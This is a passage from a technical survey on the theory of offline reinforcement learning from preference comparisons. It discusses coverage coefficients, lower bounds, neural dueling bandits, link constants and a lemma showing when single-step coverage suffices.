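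Now suppose μ_ref contains X and Y equally often. X is 0.25 above the reference average under every candidate reward, while Z is 0.15 below it in the worst case (when X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.5), so the learner picks X.

The vector v serves the same purpose in the linear algorithm. If two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate of θ. With v = 0, the margin includes that coordinate and grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Setting v = (1, 0) removes that coordinate from the margin.

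Zhan and colleagues recommend μ_ref = μ₁, which has a useful side effect. If some policy generates μ₁, its worst-case score relative to the reference is exactly zero, so the chosen policy must score at least zero. Whenever the confidence set contains the true reward, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the policy behind μ₁, for any n. (Estimating the reference average from the log adds a small error of order 1/√n.)

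### Theorem 1 and its coefficient

Theorem 1 assumes that the true reward r* belongs to G. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality relative to a target policy π_tar is then at most

C_r · κ · √(c log(N_G(1/n)/δ)/n).

The bracketing number N_G measures the size of the class G. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other and at most ε apart, and N_G(ε) is the smallest number of brackets needed to enclose the preference probabilities of every reward function in G. For a finite class, it is at most the number of functions in the class. For linear rewards with d features, its logarithm is of order d log(1/ε), so the bound again has the rate √(d/n).

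C_r is the coverage coefficient. For a candidate reward r, let e(τ) = r*(τ) − r(τ) be its error on a trajectory. Then C_r is the largest value, over all r in G, of

E[e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹)] / √E[(e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹))²],

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator τ⁰ comes from the target policy and τ¹ from μ_ref, and in the denominator they come from μ₀ and μ₁. A large C_r means that some candidate reward predicts the logged differences well and still misjudges the target policy.

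The proof has three steps. First, r* is very likely to be in the confidence set, because a wrong reward function rarely has a much higher likelihood than r*, and the bracketing number bounds the effective number of functions to consider. Second, every function in the set predicts preference probabilities on the logged data with a mean squared error of order log N_G/n. Dividing by the smallest slope of the link function converts errors in probability into errors in reward difference, which introduces the factor κ. Third, the pessimism argument from the bandit case leaves only the error on the target policy, and C_r bounds that error in terms of the error on the logged data.

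If μ_ref = μ₁, then C_r ≤ √C_tr. By Jensen's inequality, the square of the numerator is at most the mean square of e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹) under π_tar and μ₁. That mean square is at most C_tr times the mean square under μ₀ and μ₁, because only the first trajectory's distribution differs. When μ₀ and μ₁ are equal, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a slightly tighter bound, √((C_tr − 1)/2), which a class containing every possible reward function can attain.

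For smaller classes, C_r can be far below √C_tr. With linear rewards it is at most

C_lin = ‖E[φ(τ⁰)] − E[φ(τ¹)]‖_{Σ⁻¹},

if Σ is the covariance of the logged feature differences and the expectations are over π_tar and μ_ref. This is a relative condition number: it compares how far the target policy departs from the reference in each feature direction with how much the log varies in that direction. Up to logarithms, Theorem 1 then recovers the linear result of Zhu and colleagues.

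In Jiang and Xie's one-state, two-action MDP, with logged actions chosen by coin flip, √C_tr is 32 for ten steps and 1,024 for twenty. Suppose the reward is a sum of step rewards, with a separate unknown weight for each step. At each step, the feature difference between two logged trajectories has variance 1/2, and the target policy's mean feature is 1/2 above the log's. Each step therefore adds (1/2)²/(1/2) = 1/2 to C_lin², so C_lin = √(H/2), which is 2.2 for ten steps and 3.2 for twenty.

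With C_r = 2.2, the bound is 0.47 for ten steps, a million candidate reward functions of this additive form, a maximum total reward of 1 (so κ is about 5.1), 10,000 comparisons, 95% confidence and c = 1. With C_r = 32, it would be 6.7, which is vacuous.

### Unknown transitions

If the transition probabilities are also unknown, FREEHAND fits a transition model for each step by maximum likelihood, builds a confidence set around each model in the same way, and minimises over transitions as well as rewards. Theorem 4 adds a second term to the bound:

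H · r_max · C_P · √(c log(H·N_P(1/n)/δ)/n),

where N_P is the largest bracketing number among the transition classes. The factor H comes from swapping the true transitions for the learned ones a step at a time. Each swap costs at most r_max times the error of one step's model.

C_P is a coverage coefficient for single steps. With frequencies taken at each step and averaged over the two trajectories of each pair, it never exceeds C_sa. The data on the dynamics therefore need to cover only single steps, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. An unlabelled transition shows which state followed which action, while a preference label gives information only about the total rewards of two trajectories.

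### What the lower bounds require of the log

Zhan and colleagues argue that no bound for trajectory comparisons can be in terms of C_sa alone. Their Proposition 2 states that for any C ≥ 1 there is a problem with C_sa = C and C_tr = C^H. Jiang and Xie's MDP is the case C = 2, and a log that takes the target policy's action with probability 1/C at every step gives the other cases. The appendix uses a different log, which never contains a trajectory that the target policy sometimes produces, so C_tr is infinite rather than C^H. The proposition is still true, but the same kind of log reappears in the proof of Theorem 2, where it matters more.

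The simplest case of that proof has one state, two steps and two actions, a and b. Half of the logged trajectories are (a, b) and half are (b, a). Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_sa is 2 for the policy that always takes a and for the one that always takes b. Suppose that either every a earns 1 and every b earns 0, or the reverse. Both logged trajectories total 1 in either case, so every label is a coin flip and the log contains no information about which action is better. The best policy earns 2 in each case. The amounts by which any policy falls short of that in the two cases add up to 2, so every policy falls short by at least 1 in one of them.

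Theorem 2 extends this to any H ≥ 2 and any C > 1. For some problems with per-step rewards and C_sa ≤ C, the expected suboptimality is at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), regardless of n. If the log had a reward for every step, a single record would be enough to identify the optimal policy.

This separation from ordinary offline reinforcement learning depends on how the log was generated. Zhan and colleagues let μ₀ and μ₁ be any distributions over trajectories. In the example, the second action is always the opposite of the first, a pattern that a Markov policy cannot produce because it sees only the current state and step. With the same single-step frequencies, it would choose (a, a) a quarter of the time and (b, b) a quarter of the time. Their totals differ by 2, so the annotator would prefer the better one in 88% of comparisons between them, and the log would soon show which one that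 is. Theorem 2 therefore leaves open whether single-step coverage is enough for logs from one Markov policy, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, later proved that it is. Logs like the one in the example are still plausible, because pooling the output of two deterministic policies, one that plays (a, b) and one that plays (b, a), produces exactly this log.

Theorem 3 gives a lower bound of order min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)) over problems with C_tr ≤ C, which nearly matches Theorem 1 for large n. In the hard case for C ≥ 2, each logged trajectory is all-a with probability 1/C and all-b otherwise. The all-a trajectory is worth either slightly more or slightly less than 1/2, and every other trajectory is worth exactly 1/2. At most a fraction 2/C of the comparisons involve both trajectories, so the learner cannot detect a difference much smaller than √(C/n).

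Theorem 3 shows that the error must grow with the coverage coefficient. In its hard case, action a also has frequency 1/C at every step, so C_sa equals C_tr, and the theorem cannot show which coefficient is the right one when they differ. It therefore gives weaker support than it seems to for the conclusion Zhan and colleagues draw from the two theorems together, that dependence on trajectory coverage is essential.

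Trajectory coverage is unavoidable when the reward can be any function of the trajectory. Suppose a bonus goes only to the trajectory with the target's action at all 20 steps, and the logged actions were chosen at random from two options at each step. About one logged trajectory in a million receives the bonus, and no method can learn about it from the others. The argument for single-step coverage therefore requires rewards that add up over steps.

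### Collecting different labels

Another way to avoid trajectory coverage is to ask annotators about single actions. Both papers consider this variant, in which the annotator compares two actions in the same state by the total reward that would follow if all later decisions were optimal. Zhan and colleagues fit these preferences by maximum likelihood and pick the best-scoring action in each state. Their guarantee requires that the log cover the states and actions of the optimal policy, that one of the two compared actions range over all the alternatives, and that near-ties between the best action and the others be rare. If there is a clear gap between the best action and the others, the required number of comparisons grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The main weakness is that the annotator has to know how an optimal policy would continue.

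A learner may also be able to choose which trajectories to have labelled. An earlier method, OPRL, selects pairs from the existing log, such as those whose preference is most uncertain. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for OPRL that still contains a coverage coefficient for the reward. The paper also introduces Sim-OPRL, which learns a model of the environment from the log, simulates trajectories from policies that might be optimal, and asks for labels on those. Its bound has no reward coefficient but still has the term for the learned transitions. On a simulation of sepsis treatment, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale, while the uncertainty-based version of OPRL needed about 642. Both methods require new labels, so neither can be used with only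 a finished set of comparisons.

### Why this is not yet a neural tangent kernel result

Zhan and colleagues mention neural networks as a possible choice of G, and Theorem 1 doesn't rule them out. But the theorem covers a set of functions, not a training procedure, so it doesn't involve width, initialisation or learning rate. Gradient descent produces one network, while FREEHAND requires computing the network with the highest likelihood, the set of all networks with nearly that likelihood, and the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

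If the network trained in the first step falls short of the maximum log-likelihood by g, the confidence set becomes larger but still contains r*, and the proof holds with ζ + g in place of ζ. Searching the confidence set is a more serious obstacle. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty, then alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward. They give no guarantee for that version and ran no experiments with it. They also calculate the bracketing number only for linear rewards.

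An appendix by Zhu and colleagues comes closer by treating a nonlinear reward r_θ. It builds Σ from differences between gradients of r_θ at the true parameter, which is the comparison version of the covariance matrix in NeuraLCB. The error bound has the same form as in the linear case, but it has two problems. First, d is the number of parameters. Second, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink as n grows. This term is proportional to α₂, a bound on the second derivative of the reward with respect to the parameters, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

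Wide networks would help with both the α₂ term and the dependence on the parameter count d. If the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their initial values, a wide enough network makes the α₂ term arbitrarily small, because the network's curvature vanishes with width. The linear proof uses d only once, to bound the sum of σⱼ/(σⱼ + λ) over the eigenvalues σⱼ of Σ. That sum is also at most log det(I + Σ/λ), which is the same kind of quantity as the effective dimension. Zhu and colleagues use neither argument, and their analysis still assumes that the optimiser finds the exact maximum-likelihood parameters.

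## 2024–2026: fitting wide networks to comparisons instead of rewards

Verma and colleagues study comparisons of single actions, with a learner that chooses which pairs to compare. They apply the two wide-network arguments that Zhu and colleagues did not use. Most of their argument also applies to a fixed log. Its main drawback is the link constant κ, which can grow exponentially with the horizon.

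### What the logistic loss changes

The kernel regression formula for squared loss, k(x, X)H⁻¹y, has no counterpart for comparisons. Write u = √m(W − W₀) for the scaled change in the weights, and zₛ for the difference between the two actions' gradients in comparison s, divided by √m. In the linearised model the predicted reward difference is zₛᵀu, and the weights that minimise the penalised Bradley–Terry loss satisfy

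Σ (σ(zₛᵀu) − yₛ)zₛ + λu = 0.

One has to solve this equation iteratively because u also appears inside σ. The labels still enter the equation linearly, and the proofs work with the equation itself. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use that linearity in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* to handle labels that arrive late or never. For example, if 80% of labels arrive in time, counting each "1" that arrives as 1.25 and each missing label as 0 leaves the expected value of the left-hand side unchanged.

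With comparisons, the features are differences of gradients. The kernel between a comparison of a with b and a comparison of c with d is k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d). If every response has similarity 1 with itself, the difference between two unrelated responses has squared length 2, while the difference between two responses with similarity 0.9 has squared length 0.2. The second comparison therefore adds only a tenth as much to the covariance matrix. This matters for language models because two answers to one prompt share much of their input.

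A log that compares actions only within the same context identifies the reward up to a separate constant for each context, so a confidence bound can cover only reward differences within a context.

### The link constant

The slope of σ at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). If reward differences can lie anywhere between −D and D, one over the smallest slope is

κ = 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

κ is about 5 for D = 1, 150 for D = 5 and 22,000 for D = 10. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, returns over H steps can differ by up to H, so κ is roughly e^H, or about 490 million for 20 steps.

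Dividing all returns by H brings κ back to 5, but it also changes the preference probabilities the model assumes, because the labels fix the scale of a Bradley–Terry reward. A range of 1 means that annotators prefer the best trajectory to the worst only 73% of the time.

κ can be thought of as 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the most lopsided preference probability. If annotators agree 95% of the time on the most unequal pair, κ is about 21 regardless of the horizon H. κ grows exponentially in H only if preferences become ever more lopsided as trajectories get longer, as a sum of unnormalised step rewards implies.

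### The neural dueling confidence bound

Let r be the true reward, f(x; W) the trained network and z(x, x′) the scaled gradient difference between two actions. The covariance matrix is V = κλI + Σ zₛzₛᵀ. Theorem 1 of Verma and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for any two actions available in the same context, the error

|(r(x) − r(x′)) − (f(x; W) − f(x′; W))|

is at most

(κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(κλ) + 1) · ‖z(x, x′)‖_{V⁻¹} + 2ε_m.

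B is an upper bound on √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), which measures how well the reward fits the kernel. The linearisation error ε_m shrinks roughly as m^(−1/6). The quantity d̃ is a log-determinant over all pairs of available actions, whether or not the learner compared them.

The proof has four steps:

1. Some weights W* near W₀ reproduce the reward on every available action, as in NeuralUCB.
2. The trained weights also stay near W₀. The starting network treats every comparison as a coin flip, so its loss is n log 2/m. Training can only lower the loss, which limits the penalty term and hence the distance travelled. The linear approximation is therefore accurate.
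3. Comparing the equation for the trained weights with its counterpart at W* leaves only the label noise, Σ (yₛ − pₛ)zₛ, where pₛ is the true preference probability. By the mean-value theorem, dividing by the smallest slope of σ turns this noise into an error in the weights, which introduces κ.
4. A concentration inequality for martingales (sums of noise terms that each average zero given the past) bounds the noise, measured in the V⁻¹ norm, by √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)).

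The factors of √m cancel here, unlike in NeuraLCB. The third step has a smaller gap, because the definition of κ covers only true reward differences, while the mean-value theorem also involves the fitted ones, which can be larger. If the true difference is 2, the maximum the theorem allows, the smallest slope is 0.105. Ten comparisons of that pair all agree 28% of the time. When they do, with λ = 0.2 and a z of length 1, the fitted difference is 2.8, and the average slope between 2 and 2.8 is only 0.077. The proof needs a κ that also covers the differences a trained network can predict.

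Even with κ = 9.5, the value for a difference of 2, the error bound is small only with a lot of data. Suppose there are two actions per context, comparisons are spread equally over ten directions, each z has length 1, λ = 1, B = 2 and the confidence level is 95%. Ignoring ε_m, the error bound for a logged direction is about 2.4 after 10,000 comparisons, more than the largest possible difference, and 0.32 after a million. The width condition is much further from practice, because m has to exceed n¹⁴ times other factors, and n¹⁴ alone is 10⁴² for 1,000 comparisons.

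Verma and colleagues used networks of width 50 in their experiments and recomputed the gradients as the weights changed, so the theorem does not cover these networks. The algorithms beat linear baselines on synthetic rewards. One of these rewards averages about 5.6, although the theorem requires values between −1 and 1.

### Which steps need online data

None of the four steps depends on how the learner picks pairs. The martingale inequality requires only that each label's noise have mean zero given the pair and all earlier data. A fixed log meets this condition if nobody used a pair's label to decide whether to keep the pair. Discarding comparisons on which annotators disagreed would violate it.

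The confidence bound therefore still holds for the contexts in the log, given a suitable κ. It can also cover new contexts if one replays the log in order and tests each policy on the next record, as Nguyen-Tang and colleagues do.

The regret bound does require the learner to choose its comparisons online. In each round, NDB-UCB compares the action with the highest predicted reward to the action with the highest upper bound, which is the predicted reward plus a margin for uncertainty relative to the first action. If the best action is still very uncertain, the learner must therefore compare either that action or one with an even higher upper bound. The loss in each round is then at most 1.5 times the margin of the compared pair, plus linearisation error, and the comparison reduces that margin. Summing over T rounds gives a regret of order (κ√d̃ + B√(κλ))·√(d̃T).

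With a fixed log, the learner cannot direct comparisons towards the best action, so that action's margin may never shrink. An offline proof has to replace the selection rule with pessimism and a coverage condition.

### Reducing the cost of κ

A confidence bound proportional to κ is looser than necessary. Suppose the log contains n comparisons of one pair and the slope at the true difference is 1/κ. Each label has variance p(1 − p), which for the logistic function is also 1/κ. The summed noise is about √(n/κ) and the curvature of the loss is n/κ, so the error is their ratio, √(κ/n). The proof above accounts for the small slope in the curvature but bounds the noise only at order √n, which gives κ/√n. At κ = 150, this makes the error bound about 12 times larger and the number of comparisons needed 150 times larger.

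Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, remove the excess with an inequality that takes the variance of each label into account. They weight each record by the slope of σ at its true value, which gives the matrix Λ_σ = λI + Σ σ′ₛzₛzₛᵀ. For features of length at most 1, the noise in the Λ_σ⁻¹ norm is at most

8√(log(det Λ_σ / det λI) · log(4n²/δ)) + (4/√λ) log(4n²/δ).

κ does not appear. Earlier variance-sensitive inequalities contained a term proportional to the number of weights, because their proofs followed a martingale with one coordinate per weight. Bae and Lee reduce the problem to a one-dimensional martingale and apply Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound that becomes tighter when the variance is small.

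They study a learner that picks one action and receives a binary reward. Their first algorithm reduces the regret from order κd̃√T to d̃√(κT), and they state that the same improvement holds for comparisons. But the constants are large. For 10,000 records spread over ten directions, with λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the new inequality bounds the noise at about 375, while the older method gives 63 at κ = 150 and 377 at κ = 22,000. So with the printed constants, the improvement is certain only when some preferences are extremely lopsided.

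The inequality holds for any sequence in which the features come before the label, so it does not need online data. But an offline learner does not know the true slopes. It can use the worst case, Λ_σ ≥ V/κ, which brings back a factor of √κ in the confidence bound, or it can estimate each slope from the network's predictions, as the second algorithm does. The confidence result for that algorithm holds regardless of how the learner chooses actions, so an offline analysis could measure coverage with the slope-weighted matrix, which gives near-ties the most weight.

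The second algorithm's regret is of order d̃√(T/κ*), where 1/κ* is the average slope at the best actions. This rate is smaller for lopsided problems because regret here is the loss in the probability of a reward of 1. When that probability is near 1, even a large change in the latent reward barely affects it. Preference learning usually measures suboptimality in the latent reward, so this gain doesn't carry over directly. The bound also has a term of order κd̃², which is 2.2 million for κ = 22,000 and d̃ = 10. Ignoring other factors, the bound is therefore vacuous for the first 2.2 million rounds.

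Bae and Lee define κ over all weights within S/√m of their initial values, not just the true rewards. This κ can grow exponentially with S, which must be at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h). A reward that fits the kernel poorly could therefore make κ very large even if the reward is bounded by 1.

In experiments on three synthetic rewards and three classification datasets, the second algorithm performed best overall. The researchers set κ to 10 throughout, although one of the synthetic rewards reaches 20, where one over the slope is about 490 million. The results support using estimated variances as a heuristic more than they test the bound.

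### NN-PG-RLHF: neural networks and whole trajectories

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) combines neural networks, sequential decisions and trajectory comparisons. Its algorithm, NN-PG-RLHF, interacts with the environment and collects new labels as it learns. Episodes end with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). Three two-layer networks of width m represent the reward, the policy and the action values (the expected future reward after each action). Training changes only each network's first layer, which has md weights for d input features.

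The algorithm runs for N phases:

1. It samples states and actions from the latest policy and updates a covariance matrix of gradient features at initialisation. It also keeps a coverage distribution, the average of what all policies so far have visited.
2. It collects M comparisons. The first trajectory in each pair starts from an earlier coverage distribution and follows the policy trained on it. The second follows a fixed baseline policy.
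3. It trains the reward network on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, keeping the weights within a distance R of their starting values.
4. It adds a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) to the estimated reward of any action whose features are poorly covered. It then alternates T times between fitting the value network to simulated returns and updating the policy.

The final output is one of the N policies, chosen at random. The bonus is optimism, the opposite of what an offline learner needs.

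The likelihood guarantee has to allow for bias. Verma and colleagues need the linearised network to match the reward only at a finite number of points, which a wide enough network can do exactly. Du and colleagues allow trajectories through any part of the state space, where the match is only approximate. They assume that an infinitely wide network can represent the reward, and project the reward onto the linearised finite network. The labels therefore follow the projected reward only approximately. The maximum-likelihood weights must fit the labels at least as well as the projection does, so the two differ only by a statistical error of order 1/√M and an approximation error that vanishes as the width grows. Stochastic gradient descent adds a third error because it does not reach the exact maximum.

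The next problem is to turn an error in the reward weights into an error in a policy's value. Earlier analyses apply the argument that large margins cannot keep occurring to single states and actions, whereas a preference label reveals only something about a sum over the trajectory. Du and colleagues therefore leave the sum intact and bound the value error by

E[‖Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ)‖_{Σ⁻¹}] · ‖μ̂ − μ*‖_Σ,

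where Σ is the covariance of the logged trajectory differences and μ̂ − μ* is the error in the reward weights. Both factors now concern whole trajectories. Subtracting the baseline trajectory's features, and adding them back, turns the sum into the same kind of difference that Σ contains. An assumption on the baseline policy, with a constant c, controls the part added back.

This argument depends on exploration. When a new policy visits an unfamiliar direction, its trajectories enter the next phase's comparisons and the margin falls. When the log is fixed, those trajectories are never added.

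The final bound is the sum of the following terms, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each term except the last is also multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Value function fitted on explored states, used on the best policy's states | √(Aε) |
| Policy optimisation | w/√T |
| Value-network training, M_Q steps | √(βNRw)/M_Q^(1/4) |
| Number of comparisons M per phase | √(md·βwNκ)/(cM)^(1/4) |
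| Reward-network training, M_r steps | √(βwN)·(md·ℓRκ/c)^(1/4)/M_r^(1/8) |
| Limited exploration | md/(Nβ) |
| Finite width | m^(−1/16) |

A is the number of actions, ε is the squared error of the best linearised value function on the best policy's states, and β is the threshold for the bonus. The trajectory length ℓ is of order 1/(1 − γ). The quantity w = c̄√m + R bounds the length of the reward network's whole weight vector, with c̄ the largest starting length for one unit. It enters the link constant:

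κ = 2 + e^(2ℓw) + e^(−2ℓw).

A wider network thus makes the statistical terms exponentially worse. With m = 100, c̄ = 1 and ℓ = 10, and leaving out R, κ is about 10⁸⁷. Yet halving the finite-width term requires a network 65,536 times wider. The bound proves that the error converges to a floor set by the width and ε, but it gives no usable sample size. The comparison term also shrinks slowly with M, since halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

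Some of this looks avoidable. The √m comes from counting the random starting weights, which would contribute nothing to the linearised reward if the starting network output zero. Each step's reward would then be at most R in size, and the exponent would be 2ℓR. A log-determinant could probably replace the factors of md, since the margin argument naturally produces one.

Du and colleagues also use their analysis to explain why a few human labels can be enough. The algorithm fits the reward once per phase and reuses it for T policy updates, so comparisons make up roughly 1/T of all samples. In their experiment with T = 200, the settings imply 75,000 comparisons and about 30 million trajectories. The learner performed nearly as well as a method that observed true rewards, but the experiment tested only the linear version of the algorithm, in an environment with 22 states.

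### Logged comparisons with a hidden state

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) use a fixed log of trajectory comparisons. The learner sees observations but not the true state, such as a user's intentions. It estimates a model of the transitions and observations, then uses Bayes' rule to compute a belief (a probability for each hidden state) at every step. Finally, it fits a Bradley–Terry reward to belief-weighted features summed along each trajectory.

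In the neural version, one network scores possible next states and another scores possible observations, and the analysis linearises both. The reward model is a linear function of d known features. The paper's training guarantee for the transition and observation models covers only log-linear models, so the neural result assumes the accuracy of the two networks.

The error in the reward weights has a statistical part of order κ√(d/n), a part due to inaccurate beliefs, and a part due to regularisation. More comparisons reduce only the statistical part. The other two together are of order √ε_b, where ε_b is the certified average error of the beliefs. The link constant is again exponential in the horizon. If step rewards lie between −1 and 1, it reaches 22,000 at five steps.

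Errors in the beliefs must also fade over time. The theorem requires (1 − a)(4 − 3b) < 1, where a is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and b is the corresponding overlap for observations. If observations nearly reveal the state, b is close to 0 and a must exceed about 3/4. That would be a strong condition for a conversation, where what comes next depends heavily on what came before. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too conservative in nearly deterministic settings. They bound the error in the reward and leave policy optimisation to future work.

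### Offline, comparison-based and NTK-based at once

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an offline guarantee in one respect, because it bounds the loss of the final policy instead of the regret during learning. Its algorithm, Neural-ADB, repeatedly selects the context with the most uncertain pair of actions and requests a comparison. After T comparisons it returns the greedy policy, with a stated bound of order √(d̃/T) on the loss in the worst context.

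Their proof bounds every margin using the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and this eigenvalue has to grow with the number of comparisons, T. But the matrix has a row for every weight, and T comparisons can raise at most T of its eigenvalues. A network in the kernel regime has far more weights than comparisons, so the smallest eigenvalue stays at its starting value and the proof seems to fail.

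None of the five analyses in the table combines a fixed log of comparisons, a linearised reward network and a bound on the suboptimality of the resulting policy.

| Work | Data | Feedback | Linearised networks | Bound on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, neural dueling bandits | Chosen online | Pairs of actions | Reward | Regret |
| Neural-ADB | Chosen online | Pairs of actions | Reward | Final policy |
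| Bae and Lee | Chosen online | Binary rewards | Reward | Regret |
| Du and colleagues | Chosen online | Pairs of trajectories | Reward, values, policy | Final policy |
| Zolnouri and Cayci | Fixed log | Pairs of trajectories | Transitions, observations | Reward weights |

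## 2025–2026: does the data have to cover whole trajectories or only single steps?

An offline learner cannot collect trajectories missing from its log, and the 2023 lower bounds suggested that trajectory comparisons require coverage of whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues, and later Ren and Xie (2026) in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that single-step coverage, C_sa, is enough if rewards add up over the steps and a single Markov policy generated the log.

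### Errors that cancel on the log

Suppose a learner is given only the total reward of each logged trajectory and fits a reward function r̂ to those totals. Let e(s, a) be the error of r̂ at a single step and e(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Good training makes e(τ) small on the logged trajectories, but the errors at single steps can stay large if they cancel, for example +0.3 at one step and −0.3 at the next. Another policy could then visit the first of these state-action pairs without the second, leaving the +0.3 error uncancelled.

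The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma of Jia and colleagues limits this risk. For a behaviour policy μ and a target policy π,

E_π[e(τ)²] ≤ c·H³·C_sa·E_μ[e(τ)²].

The proof uses the fact that, under a Markov policy, the past and the future are independent once we know the current state:

1. Suppose e(τ) is nearly always close to zero on the log. In any state the log visits often, the error accumulated so far must then be about the same on every visit. If it varied, the later errors could not compensate, because they are independent of it.
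2. Each such state s therefore has a typical accumulated error g(s), and the errors still to come add up to about −g(s).
3. A step from s to s′ must have an error of about g(s′) − g(s).
4. The target policy takes any particular step at most C_sa times as often as the log does, so it rarely meets an exception to this rule.
5. Along its trajectories the errors therefore telescope, and their sum is close to zero.

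In the example, the state between the two steps has g = 0.3, and nearly every well-covered transition out of that state cancels the 0.3.

One factor of H comes from requiring all H steps to follow the rule. The other two come from adding up H small deviations and squaring the sum. The proof gives c = 7,425, so in Jiang and Xie's coin-flip MDP, where C_sa = 2 and C_tr = 2^H, the lemma improves on trajectory coverage only from 29 steps onwards.

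Ren and Xie use a sharper inequality, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues. It bounds the average error instead of the mean squared error and replaces c·H³ with H. In the coin-flip MDP, it already helps at three steps.

A version for reward differences has a short proof. Let A(s, a) be the amount by which taking action a in state s raises the expected total error, compared with what μ usually does there. On a logged trajectory, e(τ) minus its mean is the sum of the terms A(sₕ, aₕ) and of random surprises in the transitions. Under a Markov μ, each of these has mean zero given everything before it, so their variances add. The variance of e(τ) is then at least the sum of E_μ[A²] over the steps. The gap between π's average error and μ's is the sum of the averages of A under π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the definition of C_sa,

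(E_π[e(τ)] − E_μ[e(τ)])² ≤ H·C_sa·Var_μ(e(τ)).

### Filling in the missing rewards

Jia and colleagues apply their lemma to a simple procedure. The learner fits r̂ by least squares on half of the log, uses it to fill in step rewards on the other half, and then runs any offline algorithm that needs step rewards. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a finite class R contains the true reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted reward misjudges the value of any policy by at most order

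H^(3/2)·√(C_sa·log(|R|/δ)/n).

With ten steps, C_sa = 2, a million candidate rewards and 95% confidence, the bound with its printed constants requires about 4 × 10¹¹ trajectories for an error of 0.1. The sharper inequality reduces this to 560,000. Trajectory coverage, with C_tr = 1,024, would require 29 million.

The learner fixes r̂ before it chooses a policy, so the guarantee must use the largest C_sa among the policies the learner considers. Jiang and Xie's decision tree shows that all-policy coverage can bring back the exponential factor that the lemma removed.

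In an appendix, Jia and colleagues use pessimism to return to a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage. Like FREEHAND, their learner optimises its policy against the worst case in a confidence set, which here contains models of the transitions and rewards. The bound is again of order H^(3/2)·√(C_sa/n), apart from the logarithm of the number of models, but C_sa now concerns only the best policy.

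Fitting the reward first is even riskier when the learner gathers its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that a badly fitted reward can lead the learner to keep collecting trajectories that never correct the error. Their algorithm instead chooses rewards and values jointly. They also prove that, for one family of two-step problems with known transitions, a learner that sees only each trajectory's total reward needs a number of samples exponential in the number of reward parameters, d, while seeing the reward at each step would reduce this to about d²/ε². The offline results avoid this difficulty by assuming a log that already has good coverage.

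### Comparisons and direct preference optimisation

To handle Bradley–Terry comparisons, Jia and colleagues join the two trajectories of a pair end to end and reverse the sign of the errors in the second. The pair becomes one trajectory of 2H steps, so the lemma applies as before. With a maximum-likelihood reward, the error in the predicted difference between two policies is at most of order

H^(3/2)·V·e^(2V)·√(C_sa·log(|R|/δ)/n),

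where V is the largest possible total reward and C_sa is the larger of the two policies' coefficients. (The printed theorem has the number of policies inside the logarithm, while the proof has the number of reward functions.) The factor V·e^(2V) does the job of the link constant κ but is much larger. At V = 5 it is about 110,000, against 150 for κ.

The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) as the reward of a trajectory, where π_ref is the policy that generated the logged data and β sets the penalty for departing from it. This reward is a sum over steps, so the lemma applies. The theorem requires deterministic transitions, a policy class that contains the best penalised policy, and |log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))| ≤ V/β for every policy and trajectory. The last condition caps C_tr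 at e^(V/β), which is about 22,000 for V = 1 and β = 0.1. So the theorem still requires finite trajectory coverage, but its bound depends on C_sa. This is no improvement for a language model that generates one token at a time, because the state contains all the preceding text and C_sa therefore equals C_tr.

### Why the 2023 lower bound still holds

Neither paper's discussion of earlier work addresses the apparent conflict with the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues. The proof of that bound uses a log that no single Markov policy could have produced, and a similar log shows why the lemma does not apply in that case.

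Consider a problem with two steps, one state per step and two actions, a and b. Reward function 1 gives 1 for a at the first step and 1 for b at the second. Reward function 2 gives 1 for b at the first step and 1 for a at the second.

| Trajectory | Total under reward 1 | Total under reward 2 | Share of a log with only (a, a) and (b, b) | Share of a Markov log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
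| (b, b) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (a, b) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (b, a) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The best policy has C_sa = 2 in both logs, but a learner cannot tell from the first log whether to play (a, b) or (b, a).

The lemma's proof fails at the second step. There is only one state, but in the first log the second action always repeats the first, so the past and the future are not independent. The squared difference between the two rewards' totals is zero throughout the first log and averages 2 over the Markov log. Between these extremes, the information decreases gradually as fewer trajectories mix the two actions. If only 1% of logged trajectories were mixed, the average would be 0.04, one-fiftieth of the Markov log's.

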